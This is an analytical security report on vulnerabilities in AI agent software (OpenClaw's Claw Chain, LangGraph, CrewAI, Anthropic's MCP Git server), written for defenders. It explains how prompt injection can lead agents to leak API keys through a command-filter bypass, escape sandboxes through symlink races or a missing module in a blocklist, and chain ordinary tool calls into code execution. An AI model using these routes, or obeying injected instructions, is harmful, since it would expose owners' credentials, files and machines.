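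The test was lenient, though, because a rule succeeded if it flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw. When the researchers checked a sample of 50 warnings about OpenClaw's current code, only 6 were correct. Some of the rules' success may come from flagging risky files without finding the flaw itself.

The 446 advisories in the same data fall into 84 classes of weakness. The largest class, in which someone gets around a permission check, has 77 advisories, or 17%. A central checkpoint should help with those, but it would do little for the 17 advisories on exhausted resources, where, for instance, a program accepts input of any size until it runs out of memory.

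The command filter doesn't fit the explanation well either. It was already a central component for approving commands, and it failed because it could not predict the shell's behaviour. Moving it to a single checkpoint would not fix that. In the sandbox, the check was missing altogether. OpenClaw passed on Docker settings without checking them, so a bad setting could remove the isolation, and the developers had to add nearly 700 lines of code to prevent this.

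Suwansathit and colleagues claim too much even about the channels. They attribute the 119 channel advisories in the April count to "a single recurring root cause", changeable names, but such names account for only 13 of 35 in their own February breakdown. They also trace the command-policy advisories to one mistaken premise, but work through only three of them in detail.

The study also has no comparison group. It covers one project that grew extremely fast, and a platform with a central checkpoint might have had just as many flaws under the same conditions. Some of the repetition comes from how researchers work, because they use published flaws to decide what to search for next. The five adapter flaws in June were found this way. Scattered checks explain well why a fix in one place so often missed the same error in another, but they explain the total of 470 less convincingly.

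### What users and developers report

Advisories cover flaws in the software, but owners can also create security problems by how they set it up. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for both kinds of problem in public discussions. They used two language models to pick 1,218 candidates from more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, and human reviewers kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

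The researchers then labelled every weakness they found evidence for, producing 521 labels of 59 types. Access problems made up 35.3% of the labels, exposure of sensitive data 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. Injection means that untrusted content influences the model or the software. Two people coded each item independently, and across the study's coding tasks they agreed exactly on 96.6% of items.

Many of the Reddit posts describe problems that would not lead to an advisory. Owners had left gateways open to the internet, turned off the sandbox or kept no record of what the agent did. One owner's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about 2 million tokens (the units of text that model services charge for) in six hours. The advice in the comments was mostly general. Of 543 suggestions, 27% were about giving the agent less access and 17% were about isolating it. Both measures limit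 the damage regardless of the flaw.

Akhond and colleagues largely agree with Suwansathit and colleagues that the problems are recurring failures at trust boundaries, not isolated bugs. Their data give this only modest support because the categories are so broad. "Access" covers both an owner who left a gateway open and a developer who forgot a permission check, and these need different remedies. The posts are also not all independent observations. One mentions more than 900 exposed gateways, which are unlikely to be a single owner's experience. Akhond and colleagues treat the posts and issues as reports of concerns, and do not claim that each is a confirmed vulnerability or that the percentages show how common the problems are.

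### What advisory counts leave out

The number of advisories depends heavily on how many people are looking for flaws. In the last twelve days of February, researchers examining old OpenClaw code added 150 advisories to the first 73, so the increase did not reflect a matching rise in danger. A project with few advisories may be safer, or it may have had less scrutiny.

The total also depends on what counts as one advisory. OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) covers two unrelated problems in a single entry, while each of the three ways around the command filter has its own. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that uses OpenClaw as its example, found "100+" advisories in public trackers for the first five months after the project became famous, and notes that security vendors reported larger totals because they grouped the records differently.

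A total also doesn't show how serious the flaws are, because it counts a critical flaw the same as a minor one. Of the 446 advisories that Zhang and colleagues examined, 12 were critical, 134 were high, and 300 were medium or low. Even the individual severity scores leave out what flaws can do in combination.

Some flaws never get an advisory. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) examined 2,766 vulnerabilities in eBPF, a part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs inside the operating system. Most of the records came from the developers' own fixes, while public disclosures and automated reports covered only a limited part. Linux and OpenClaw are very different, but OpenClaw's developers could also fix a flaw without announcing it.

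Finally, the maintainers do not count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, which affects how the surfaces compare. The agent's context accounts for only 11 of the 470 advisories, even though hostile text there can start an attack on almost any other part of the system. If a web page causes the model to misuse a tool that the owner has left unrestricted, the owner may lose files or money, but the incident does not add to the advisory count.

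## OpenClaw, spring 2026: four flaws that lead out of the sandbox

Owners turn on OpenClaw's sandbox to limit the damage if the model follows hostile instructions. In April 2026 the data-security company Cyera reported four flaws, which it called Claw Chain. An attacker could combine them to reach files outside the sandbox, steal credentials, gain the owner's permissions and make lasting changes to the host. The attacker must first get code running inside the sandbox by some other means.

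### What the attacker needs first

Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) lists a prompt injection, a malicious plugin and other compromised input as possible starting points. An agent with a shell tool normally runs commands in its sandbox, so a successful prompt injection may be enough to give an attacker a foothold there. Attackers who cannot influence the agent at all are ruled out, but that is not very reassuring, because a sandbox exists to contain code that has already gone wrong. A malicious plugin is an odder starting point because it may have no sandbox to escape. OpenClaw's security model treats installed plugins as trusted, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) restates.

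Two of the flaws are in the code for OpenShell, one of three systems that can provide OpenClaw's sandbox. OpenClaw's documentation lists Docker as the default, so these two flaws affected only owners who had chosen OpenShell. Owners who had left sandboxing off were no safer, because the agent's commands already ran on their host.

OpenShell runs commands in a remote sandbox. In its default "mirror" mode, the main copy of the agent's work folder stays on the owner's host. OpenClaw copies the folder into the sandbox before each command and copies the results back afterwards. The agent's file tools go through a "filesystem bridge", which is meant to keep them inside the work folder. A bug in the bridge can let the agent reach other files on the host, even if the sandbox is secure.

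### A path that changes after the check

Both OpenShell flaws are time-of-check to time-of-use races. In such a race, an attacker changes something after a program has checked that it is safe but before the program uses it. Here the attacker used a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects any program that opens it to another location.

| Moment | OpenClaw's filesystem bridge | Attacker's code |
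|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks a path and finds that it is inside the work folder | |
| 2 | | Replaces part of the path with a symbolic link that leads elsewhere |
| 3 | Opens the same path, follows the link and reads or writes outside the folder | |

The check gives the right answer at moment 1. The mistake is to assume that the path still leads to the same place at moment 3. The gap may be very short, but a program can try repeatedly and has to succeed only once.

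CVE-2026-44113 is the race in reading files, which could expose credentials and source code. CVE-2026-44112 is the race in writing files, which could let an attacker change OpenClaw's configuration or plant a program that runs later. The project's advisories do not explain how code in a remote sandbox changes a path on the host. Mirror mode might allow this if its copying preserves links.

The fix for reading reverses the order of the steps. According to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), OpenClaw now opens the file first and checks its actual location before returning any content. Changing the path at that point has no effect, because the program already has the file open. This order is less safe for writing, because opening a file to write can create or empty it before the check runs. OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) describes the fix for writing: OpenClaw now works out the true destination,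 refuses symbolic links in the path and uses functions that cannot write outside the work folder.

The developers had fixed two similar race conditions in March, in version 2026.3.11. One, described in OSV's *GHSA-xvx8-77m6-gwg6*, let code in the sandbox redirect a file as OpenClaw moved it into place, but only to a location within the container's view of the file system. The other, described in GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026), arose because OpenClaw checked a file's final destination but not the folder where it first created a temporary copy.

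OpenShell also had an earlier sandbox escape that didn't require a race condition. In mirror mode, files from the sandbox could become "hooks", scripts that the gateway runs on the host at startup, according to GitLab's *GHSA-m563-373q-885c* (2026). The escape worked only if the owner had enabled the hooks, and the developers fixed it in version 2026.3.28.

### Secrets in a command that passed the filter

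CVE-2026-44115 is a flaw in the filter that checks the agent's commands against the owner's list of permitted ones. A shell command can include a block of text, called a heredoc, which the shell passes to a program as input. Depending on how the command marks the block, the shell either passes the text on unchanged or first replaces parts of it with other values. OpenClaw's filter missed these replacements.

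Those values can come from environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. They often include API keys, the passwords that programs use for online services. Suppose an owner permits a program that only prints text, and a manipulated agent gives it a block that refers to a variable containing an API key. The filter approves the command because the program is on the list and the text looks harmless. The shell then replaces the reference with the key, the program prints it, and the output returns to the model's context. Hostile instructions could then make the model send the key to the attacker.

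The assessors disagree about how much an attacker could gain from the flaw. GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, classes it as information exposure and rates it moderate. VulnCheck's *Shell Expansion Bypass in Unquoted Heredocs via Exec Allowlist* describes it as a way to run commands the owner never approved and scores it 8.7 (high). VulnCheck's description fits how shells work, because a shell can also fill in part of a text by running another command and inserting its output.

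Which keys a leak could expose also depends on where the command runs. Commands in OpenClaw's Docker sandbox do not inherit the host's environment variables, so a leak there would expose only keys that the owner had put in the sandbox. A leak on the host could expose any key that OpenClaw passes to its commands.

The April fix made the filter track these blocks and reject replacements in them, but the filter still has to predict what the shell will do. In February, GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026) described a related error, in which the filter checked a command before the shell filled in its values. GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) reported the error again in July for commands on paired devices.

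### A client that declared itself the owner

OpenClaw offers some of its tools to other programs on the same machine through a local MCP connection, and it reserves certain tools for the owner. A program needed a valid bearer token to connect, and it also sent a label, `senderIsOwner`, indicating whether it was acting for the owner. OpenClaw checked the token but not the label, so any program with a valid token could claim to be the owner. This flaw, CVE-2026-44118, has a severity score of 7.8. According to Cyera, an attacker could use it to control the gateway's configuration, scheduled jobs and settings for where commands run.

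According to Corgea's copy of the project's advisory, OpenClaw now issues different tokens to owners and other callers, and identifies owners by token alone, ignoring the old label. This is a stronger repair than the one to the command filter because it removes the false claim, so no filter has to recognise it.

However, identifying a caller doesn't help unless every function applies the right rules to that caller. In July, GitLab listed another flaw in the same local connection. It let non-owner callers bypass the restrictions on owner-only tools.

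### How far the four flaws form a chain

In Cyera's account, the attacker first gets code into the sandbox, then steals data with the read race and the command flaw, becomes the owner through the false label, and finally uses the write race to make lasting changes. But the flaws depend on each other much less than this order suggests.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
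| Read race (44113) | Code in an OpenShell sandbox | Files outside the work folder |
| Write race (44112) | Code in an OpenShell sandbox | Changes to files outside the work folder |
| Command filter (44115) | An agent restricted by a list of permitted commands | Secrets, and possibly commands not on the list |
| Owner label (44118) | A program on the same machine with a valid token | The owner's permissions |

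The only clear dependency is that the attacker needs a token to claim to be the owner. A compromised program may already have one for its normal work. Otherwise the attacker has to steal one first, and either the read race or the command flaw could expose it. The attacker's code must also be able to reach the local connection, which a sandbox without network access should prevent. Cyera's summary does not explain how the attacker gets the token or reaches the connection from inside OpenShell.

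An attacker can exploit the write race without any of the other three flaws. An attacker with the owner's permissions doesn't need the write race, because scheduled jobs and changed settings can already survive a restart. Cyera acknowledges some of this independence when it writes that an attacker can use three of the flaws "in parallel from one entry point", though it doesn't name the three. Fixing any one flaw stops a true exploit chain, but an owner who fixed only the write race in Claw Chain would still have been open to data theft and perhaps to a takeover through the owner label.

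SecurityWeek's *‘Claw Chain’ OpenClaw Flaws Allow Sandbox Escape, Backdoor Delivery* quotes Cyera as saying that the chain does not rely on "a single critical exploit like arbitrary command execution". That understates what the attacker needs at the start, which is code already running in the sandbox. Cyera, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, also argues that each step looks like normal agent behaviour to security tools. This is plausible for a single file read, but less so for a program that keeps swapping links to win a race.

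### Container settings that undo the isolation

The OpenShell races did not affect owners who used Docker, but those owners had earlier been at risk because OpenClaw failed to check Docker settings. A container's settings determine which folders and networks it can reach, so an attacker who could exploit a bad setting did not need a flaw in Docker.

One risky setting is a bind mount, which makes a folder or file on the host available inside the container. If an owner mounts Docker's control socket, a program in the container can use it to start another container with access to the host's whole disk. Another risky setting is host networking, which lets the container use the host's network connections. Programs in the sandbox can then reach services that accept connections only from the same machine, as the gateway does by default.

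OpenClaw now blocks host networking. By June, its documentation also listed blocked mounts, including the Docker socket, system folders and common locations for credentials. OpenClaw resolves symbolic links before checking a mount, so a link with a harmless name cannot hide a blocked folder. Owners can still mount other folders, which gives the agent direct access to them.

These checks protect mainly against an owner's mistakes and against attackers who can change only some settings. An attacker who controls the whole configuration, for example through the write race, could turn the sandbox off.

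### Why one flaw has scores of 9.6 and 6.3

The Hacker News published two scores for the write race, 9.6 and 6.3, without explaining the difference. The scores come from two assessors who disagreed about how hard the attack is and what harm it does.

VulnCheck, which issued the CVE, first scored the flaw 5.3, according to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026). The change log in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) shows a separate analysis the next day, evidently by the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The log lists the individual ratings but not the overall score, which is 6.3 by the CVSS formula. VulnCheck raised its score to 9.6 on May 13, two days before Cyera published its report. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), gives no reason for the change.

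| Date | Assessor | Difficulty | Reach of the harm | Type of harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | VulnCheck | High | The flawed component | Altered data | 5.3 |
| May 7 | NVD | High | Beyond it | Altered data | 6.3 |
| May 13 | VulnCheck | Low | Beyond it | Altered data and loss of service | 9.6 |

NVD's rating of the reach is more convincing than VulnCheck's first one, because a write that escapes the sandbox harms something outside it. Adding loss of service is also reasonable, since someone who can overwrite the right file can stop a system from working. The low difficulty rating is harder to defend because the CVSS guidance lists having to win a race condition as an example of high difficulty, although an attacker with code in the sandbox can keep trying. With high difficulty and VulnCheck's other revised ratings, the formula gives a score of 8.2.

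A disagreement about difficulty would also explain the read race's two scores, 7.7 and 6.3, because changing that one judgement moves the score by exactly the difference between them. The flaw scored 9.6 is critical under CVSS 3.1 but high under the newer CVSS 4.0, where VulnCheck's revised score is 8.4.

None of these scores is evidence of attacks. On May 7, CISA recorded no exploitation of the write race and judged that attackers could not easily automate it. OpenCVE's mid-May entry shows that the flaw was not in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. CVEFeed counts five public demonstrations or exploits, but it automatically collects any code repository that mentions the CVE. Three of the five are described as a news digest, a list of AI projects and a tracker of OpenClaw vulnerabilities, and the other two have no description.

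### What the internet scans counted

Cyera also reported that about 65,000 OpenClaw servers were visible on the internet in May according to Shodan, and about 180,000 according to ZoomEye. Both are search engines that scan for reachable machines. A CybersecurityNews headline listed by CVEFeed gives the total as 245,000, the sum of the two counts.

That sum would be right only if the search engines had found no servers in common. Both scan the same internet, so they probably found many of the same ones. If ZoomEye had found every server that Shodan did, the combined total would be 180,000. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* more sensibly treats the figures as a range. But the large gap between them suggests that the search engines differ in how they recognise an OpenClaw server or how long they keep old results. A United Nations University article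 gives another figure, 135,000 for early 2026.

A server that answers a scan may be running the latest version and require a valid token. The scans also don't show whether its owner uses OpenShell, and the two race conditions apply only if they do.

Internet exposure is a poor measure of the risk from Claw Chain, because the attack can begin when the agent reads a hostile web page or document, even on a machine that accepts no outside connections. Closing the gateway to the internet still prevents other attacks, including direct use of a stolen token.

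### Sandboxing in OpenClaw 2.0

The technology site TechSpot reported that sandboxing "remains off by default" in OpenClaw 2.0, released as version 2026.8.1 at the end of August. Franzen had described stronger sandboxing in this version, but it protects only owners who turn it on.

The documentation from before 2.0 suggests that the maintainers might leave the sandbox off because it creates obstacles for people trying an assistant for the first time. Owners who installed OpenClaw in the usual way had to build a Docker image (the template for a container) before the default sandbox would run. The container had no network connection, so they could not install extra software inside it. With OpenShell, the agent could not use a sandboxed browser.

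OpenClaw already had a compromise mode, called "non-main", that left the owner's main chat on the host but put other sessions, including group chats, in a sandbox. This separated strangers' messages from the host, but a hostile web page that the agent opened during the owner's main chat could still lead it to run commands on the host.

The new set-up process makes the choice easier to overlook. According to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, OpenClaw's team simplified or removed many settings and moved the rest out of the initial set-up. The announcement does not mention the sandbox default.

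Other defaults did improve. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the installer now stops before exposing a gateway to a network without a login. TechSpot adds that OpenClaw now hides credentials that users enter when asked, so they do not reach the chat history or the model. This reduces what an attacker can find in a conversation, but does not by itself protect keys stored in files or environment variables.

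The new shared sessions let several people work with one agent, and owners or administrators can limit someone to reading or suggesting changes. According to Pogorelec, the developers warn that these controls are not a security boundary, so the maintainers' earlier advice on separate gateways still applies.

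## LangGraph, CrewAI and the MCP Git server: chains in the components agents are built from

Between June 2025 and January 2026, the security researcher Yarden Porat and colleagues reported flaws in three components that developers use to build agents: the libraries LangGraph and CrewAI, and the Git server that Anthropic maintains as a reference for other MCP servers. Porat published the work through Cyata and Check Point, which both sell security products. The maintainers of all three components have acknowledged the flaws, but sometimes disagree with the researchers about their severity.

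### LangGraph: from a search filter to running code

LangGraph saves an agent's state in checkpoints so that a conversation can continue later or an interrupted job can resume. The code that stores and retrieves checkpoints is called a checkpointer. One checkpointer uses SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a single file. An application can retrieve past checkpoints from it and filter them by labels such as the user's name or the step number.

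A filter consists of a label and a value. LangGraph passed the value to the database separately, as data, which is safe, but it pasted the label into the text of the query. Anyone who could choose the label could therefore write part of the query. This flaw, CVE-2025-67644, is an SQL injection, named after the language the queries are written in. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), a copy of the advisory by LangGraph's maintainer, LangChain, shows an altered label that makes the database return every checkpoint it holds.

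*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) extends the injection to show how an attacker could add an invented row to the query results. SQL can combine the results of two queries, and the second query can specify the exact values to return. LangGraph would treat the invented row as a checkpoint, even though the database had never stored it.

The attacker then needed a second flaw to make LangGraph do something dangerous with the row. To save its data, a program serializes the objects in its memory, which means converting them into a sequence of bytes. Deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. This is safe for numbers and plain text, but in some formats for more complex objects, the bytes can include the name of the code that should rebuild them. Whoever wrote the bytes can then choose what code runs when the program reads them.

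LangGraph's decoder reads MessagePack, a compact format that LangGraph's developers had extended to handle Python objects. In one variant of the extension, the bytes contained a module name, a function name and an argument, and the decoder loaded the module and called the function. It accepted any function, including the one that passes commands to the operating system. This flaw is CVE-2026-28277.

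An attacker could combine the two flaws in a single search. When the application requests the conversation history from the database, the doctored label adds a row containing the attacker's bytes, and the decoder runs the attacker's command while rebuilding the fake checkpoint. Both parts of LangGraph relied on the database to return only what LangGraph had saved.

### How the advisories treated the two halves

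LangChain's December 10, 2025 advisory on the injection scores it 7.3 and discusses only access to data. It says the flaw "may not constitute a privilege escalation", because people who can choose filter labels probably already have access to the database. That may be true of reading the database, but permission to search a history does not normally include permission to run programs on the server.

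The advisory on the decoder followed on March 5, 2026, with a score of 6.8. According to GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), LangChain considered the flaw a matter of "defense-in-depth", since an attacker would first need to change the stored checkpoints, and knew of no practical way to exploit it in existing installations. This was a fair description for applications with the December patch. But in applications with the old SQLite package, an attacker could reach the decoder without changing any stored data. The March advisory doesn't mention this route, although Porat had reported both flaws on November 19, so a developer with a well-protected database could reasonably have decided that the update could wait.

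The severity scores also treat the flaws separately. The assessors assumed that the injection needs local access and that the decoder flaw needs high privileges and access from a neighbouring network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) raises the decoder flaw's score to 7.2 by allowing an attack from any network, but still assumes high privileges. If an application offers history searches over the internet, none of these limits applies to the combined attack. Under the CVSS formula, an easy network attack that gives full control of the application scores 8.8 if the attacker needs an ordinary account and 9.8 if no account is needed.

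### Which LangGraph applications were exposed

The code-execution chain worked only if a team ran its own LangGraph server with the SQLite checkpointer, let users fetch checkpoint history, and let them choose the filter's labels. A search form with fixed labels was safe, even if users could type any value into it. LangChain's hosted service was also safe because it uses PostgreSQL instead of SQLite and does not let customers change the checkpointer.

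Porat reports that LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month. That figure is a poor guide to the number of vulnerable applications, because many developers will never have offered their users this kind of search. Neither Porat nor LangChain estimates how many have. As of March 6, CISA had recorded no exploitation of the decoder flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026).

Porat's report also covers a third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, which is not part of this chain. It has a score of 6.5 and affects the JavaScript package that stores checkpoints in the Redis database. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-27022*, which reproduces the advisory, an attacker could widen a search of one conversation to cover all of them. The attacker could only retrieve real checkpoints, not invent one, so the result was a leak of other users' conversations. However, the conditions for this leak were easier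 to meet, because the Redis package mishandled values as well as labels, so an ordinary search box could be enough for an attack.

| Flaw | Affected part | Score | Date of fix | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQLite checkpointer | 7.3 | December 10, 2025 | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Redis checkpointer (JavaScript) | 6.5 | February 20, 2026 | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
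| CVE-2026-28277 | MessagePack decoder | 6.8 | March 5, 2026 | langgraph 1.0.10, with strict mode on |

The Hacker News (2026) gives 1.0.1 as the fixed version of the Redis package, but Porat and the advisory both give 1.0.2.

### A decoder fix that only warns by default

The last row of the table needs qualifying, because although LangGraph has had an option since March to restrict its decoder to a list of safe types, developers have to turn it on. Otherwise the decoder logs a warning about an unfamiliar type and rebuilds it anyway. LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), the description of a November 14 release, confirms that the default still allows any Python type. The official CVE record still wrongly states "No known patch is public", but a developer who believed this and looked for other protection would be safer than one who updated LangGraph and assumed the decoder was secure.

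Porat acknowledges that the SQL fix broke the chain. The decoder matters if an attacker finds another way to supply a checkpoint, such as by using a stolen database password. LangChain warns in its documentation that anyone who can write to the checkpoint database may be able to run code.

LangChain is cautious because applications save their own types of object in checkpoints, and strict decoding can stop them from resuming old conversations correctly. A forum user, sog, quoted the warning in *How to register type in langgraph*. It states that an unfamiliar type "will be blocked in a future version", which suggests that the default will eventually change. The user had tried to silence the warning with a setting that does not exist.

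Researchers also found code-execution flaws in the same component before and after this one. Both involved JSON, a text format that LangGraph can read in addition to MessagePack. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) reported one of them in November 2025, with a score of 7.4. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, LangGraph switched to JSON when certain invalid characters in a state prevented MessagePack from saving it. LangChain fixed the flaw in version 3.0 of the checkpoint package.

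In his report of June 11, 2026, Porat wrote that the JSON format did not lead to code execution. Five days later, OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) announced a flaw in how LangGraph decoded that format, and according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), the flaw could allow code execution. The fix is in langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1, so the versions Porat recommended are no longer enough. The flaw also limits the protection that a stricter MessagePack decoder can give by itself, because each database row includes a label for its format, and an attacker who could forge a row could also choose which decoder would read it.

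### CrewAI: a safeguard that disappeared without notice

CrewAI's Code Interpreter tool let an agent write Python code and run it, normally in a Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, the tool ran the code in a weaker environment called SandboxPython without a clear warning. The CERT Coordination Center, a US government-sponsored organisation that helps researchers and developers coordinate the disclosure of flaws, lists this as CVE-2026-2275 in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026).

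A system fails open if it keeps working after a safeguard breaks down, and fails closed if it stops. CrewAI's tool failed open when Docker was unavailable. CrewAI had documented this behaviour, which was convenient for developers who had not installed Docker. But a team could test an agent with Docker running, lose Docker later and not notice, because the agent would still produce its usual results. If the tool had failed closed, the team would have seen an error and could have restarted Docker.

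SandboxPython relied on a blocklist of Python modules. The list omitted `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python call C functions. Restrictions inside Python do not apply to those functions, so code could use them to escape the sandbox and act on the machine. CrewAI's developers acknowledged the omission. Cyera's researchers later found that blocklists in seven other products had also failed to account for `ctypes`, as they report in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*.

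The attack works only if the developer has enabled code execution or added the tool to an agent. The attacker must also influence the agent, by talking to it or by placing a prompt injection in something it reads. Finally, Docker must be missing or not working. The CERT Coordination Center does not describe a way for the attacker to cause this, so an attacker may have to find a machine where Docker is already unavailable.

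A second entry, CVE-2026-2287, describes CrewAI's failure to check properly that Docker is still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checks for Docker at the start of every run and falls back if it finds none. If that is right, the two entries describe much the same weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) scores the fallback 9.6, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026) scores the missing check 9.8, so each is critical on its own. But CVSS assumes the vulnerable configuration is in place, so the scores don't reflect how often Docker is missing.

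Of the other two flaws, CVE-2026-2285 let CrewAI's JSON loader read any file on the server, and CVE-2026-2286 let its search tools fetch any web address, including addresses on the internal network. The second is a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests that the attacker could not send directly. Cloud providers often run an internal service that gives credentials to the machines on their network, so such a request can expose those credentials.

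The CERT Coordination Center writes that an attacker could chain all four flaws, and SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* describes all four as dependent on the Code Interpreter. The flaws seem less closely connected than that. An attacker who can already run code on the server has little need for a tool that reads files, and an agent with a vulnerable search tool could leak credentials even if Docker was working. The clearest chain starts with a prompt injection, relies on Docker being missing, and ends with the module that the list left out.

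### From a longer blocklist to removing the tool

The CERT Coordination Center notified CrewAI on January 5, 2026, and published its note on March 30, when no complete patch existed. At that point CrewAI planned to add `ctypes` to the list of forbidden modules and was considering an option to fail closed.

CrewAI's developers eventually took the more drastic step of removing the Code Interpreter and deprecating the settings for code execution, according to the version 1.14.0 release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *crewai 1.14.0*. They also added checks on file paths and web addresses to deal with the other two flaws. On May 20, CrewAI told the CERT Coordination Center that current releases fixed all four flaws. The center added this statement to its note but left in the earlier sentence about the missing patch, so the note now contradicts itself.

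Removing the tool is a stronger fix than extending the list because it leaves no weak sandbox to fall back on. CrewAI now directs developers to external sandbox services. Developers who connect one must still decide what the agent does when the service is unreachable, and could repeat the original mistake.

The new address check had its own flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62240* (2026), CrewAI looked up where an address led, confirmed that the destination was not internal, and then passed on the original address for the request. An attacker who controlled the address could make it lead somewhere harmless during the check and to an internal service afterwards, or redirect the request. The same gap between check and use let attackers out of OpenClaw's OpenShell sandbox. CrewAI fixed its flaw in version 1.15.1, so developers who rely on the address check need at least that version.

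### The MCP Git server: safe tools in an unsafe combination

Git is a program that records the history of a software project. It keeps this history and its settings for the project in a hidden folder, and the whole project folder is called a repository. Anthropic's MCP server for Git, `mcp-server-git`, lets a model read, search and change repositories. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in the server that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection.

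| Flaw | What the server did wrong | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | It created a repository in any folder the model named | Use Git tools on files outside any project | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | It ignored the owner's setting that limited it to one repository | Reach other repositories on the machine | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | It passed the model's text to Git without checking for command options | Overwrite files | 2025.12.18 |

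With these flaws alone, a manipulated model could destroy files or read private ones into its context. Cyata notes that reading a file this way does not send it to the attacker. For that, the agent would also need a tool that can send data out.

To run code, the attacker needed a tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server, which many people use alongside the Git server. A repository's settings can name a command for Git to run on files as the user adds them to the project. Git trusts these settings because normally only someone working on the project can edit them, but the filesystem server handles the settings file like any other text file.

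The attack consists of ordinary tool calls. The manipulated model first uses the Git server to create a repository in a folder the filesystem server can write to. It then uses the filesystem server to put the attacker's command in the repository's settings. Finally, it uses the Git server to add a file, which causes Git to run the command.

Cyata's researchers had first tried Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, but a hook needs permission to run as a program, and the filesystem server cannot grant it. The command in the settings doesn't need that permission. Someone reviewing the filesystem server might therefore have wrongly concluded from the missing permission that the server could not be used to start programs.

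Reviewing each server separately would probably miss the problem. A reviewer of the filesystem server would check whether it stays inside the permitted folders, and in this attack it does. A reviewer of the Git server could see that it creates repositories in the wrong places, but also that it can't edit their settings. The two servers never communicate directly, but the agent can call both, so a single prompt injection can direct both. As with the note-taking feature and the add-on loader in the earlier hypothetical example, one part writes files that the other trusts.

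The three fixes change the Git server but do not restrict what the filesystem server can write. Anthropic removed the Git server's tool for creating repositories, and the server now enforces the limit to one repository. If an owner gives both servers access to the same existing repository, an attacker might still be able to change its settings. Cyata does not say whether this works, but it advises owners to review which MCP servers they run together.

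The filesystem server had also had flaws that let an attacker write outside its permitted folders, as Beber reported in *EscapeRoute* for the security company Cymulate. On a machine with both sets of flaws, the attacker would not have needed to use a folder that the owner had opened to the filesystem server.

Cyata, which sells controls for AI agents, stresses that the Git server's flaws worked "on any configuration out of the box". That is true of reading and overwriting files, but running code required a second tool. Most AI code editors met that requirement, according to Cyata, because they had either the filesystem server or a built-in way to write files, though some have since become stricter.

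### From "informative" to accepted

Cyata first reported the problem on June 24, 2025, describing the ignored repository limit and the file leak. The next day the report was marked "informative", a label for reports that need no immediate action. Cyata then looked for more serious consequences and submitted a second report on July 6, covering file overwriting and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24 and accepted it on September 10.

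The repository limit was just as broken in June as in September, but by September Cyata could show what it led to when combined with other flaws and another tool. A researcher with less time, or less interest in publicity, might have stopped after the first answer.

According to GitLab, version 2025.9.25 removed the tool for creating repositories, which broke the chain as Cyata describes it. The fix for the other two flaws came on December 17, almost six months after the first report, but sources disagree on which version contains it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) told users to install version 2025.12.17 "when it is released", and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists the same version. Cyata lists 2025.12.18, which is the safer choice because it is later.

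The findings became public on January 20, 2026, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no attacks. The Hacker News (2026) lists scores between 7.1 and 8.8 under CVSS 3 and between 6.3 and 6.5 under CVSS 4.0. Cyata attributed the difference to CVSS 4.0's finer detail, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). For the ignored repository limit, the CVSS 4.0 assessment assigns all the harm to systems other than the Git server. None of these scores covers the attack that needs the filesystem server.

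### Who has to install the fix

An OpenClaw owner can update OpenClaw, but someone who uses a product built on LangGraph usually has to wait for the product's developer to update the library and release a new version. The developer has to know that the product contains the vulnerable part and which package to update. LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer is a separate package, so a developer who updated only `langgraph` to the version in the March advisory could still have had the SQL injection vulnerability.

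Turning on the strict decoder can also require work from other companies that write their own checkpointers for LangGraph. LangChain warns that the restrictions may not apply to a checkpointer that doesn't support them. The database company MongoDB had to change its checkpointer before developers could pass certain safety options to the decoder, according to MongoDB's *[LangGraph] Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules*.

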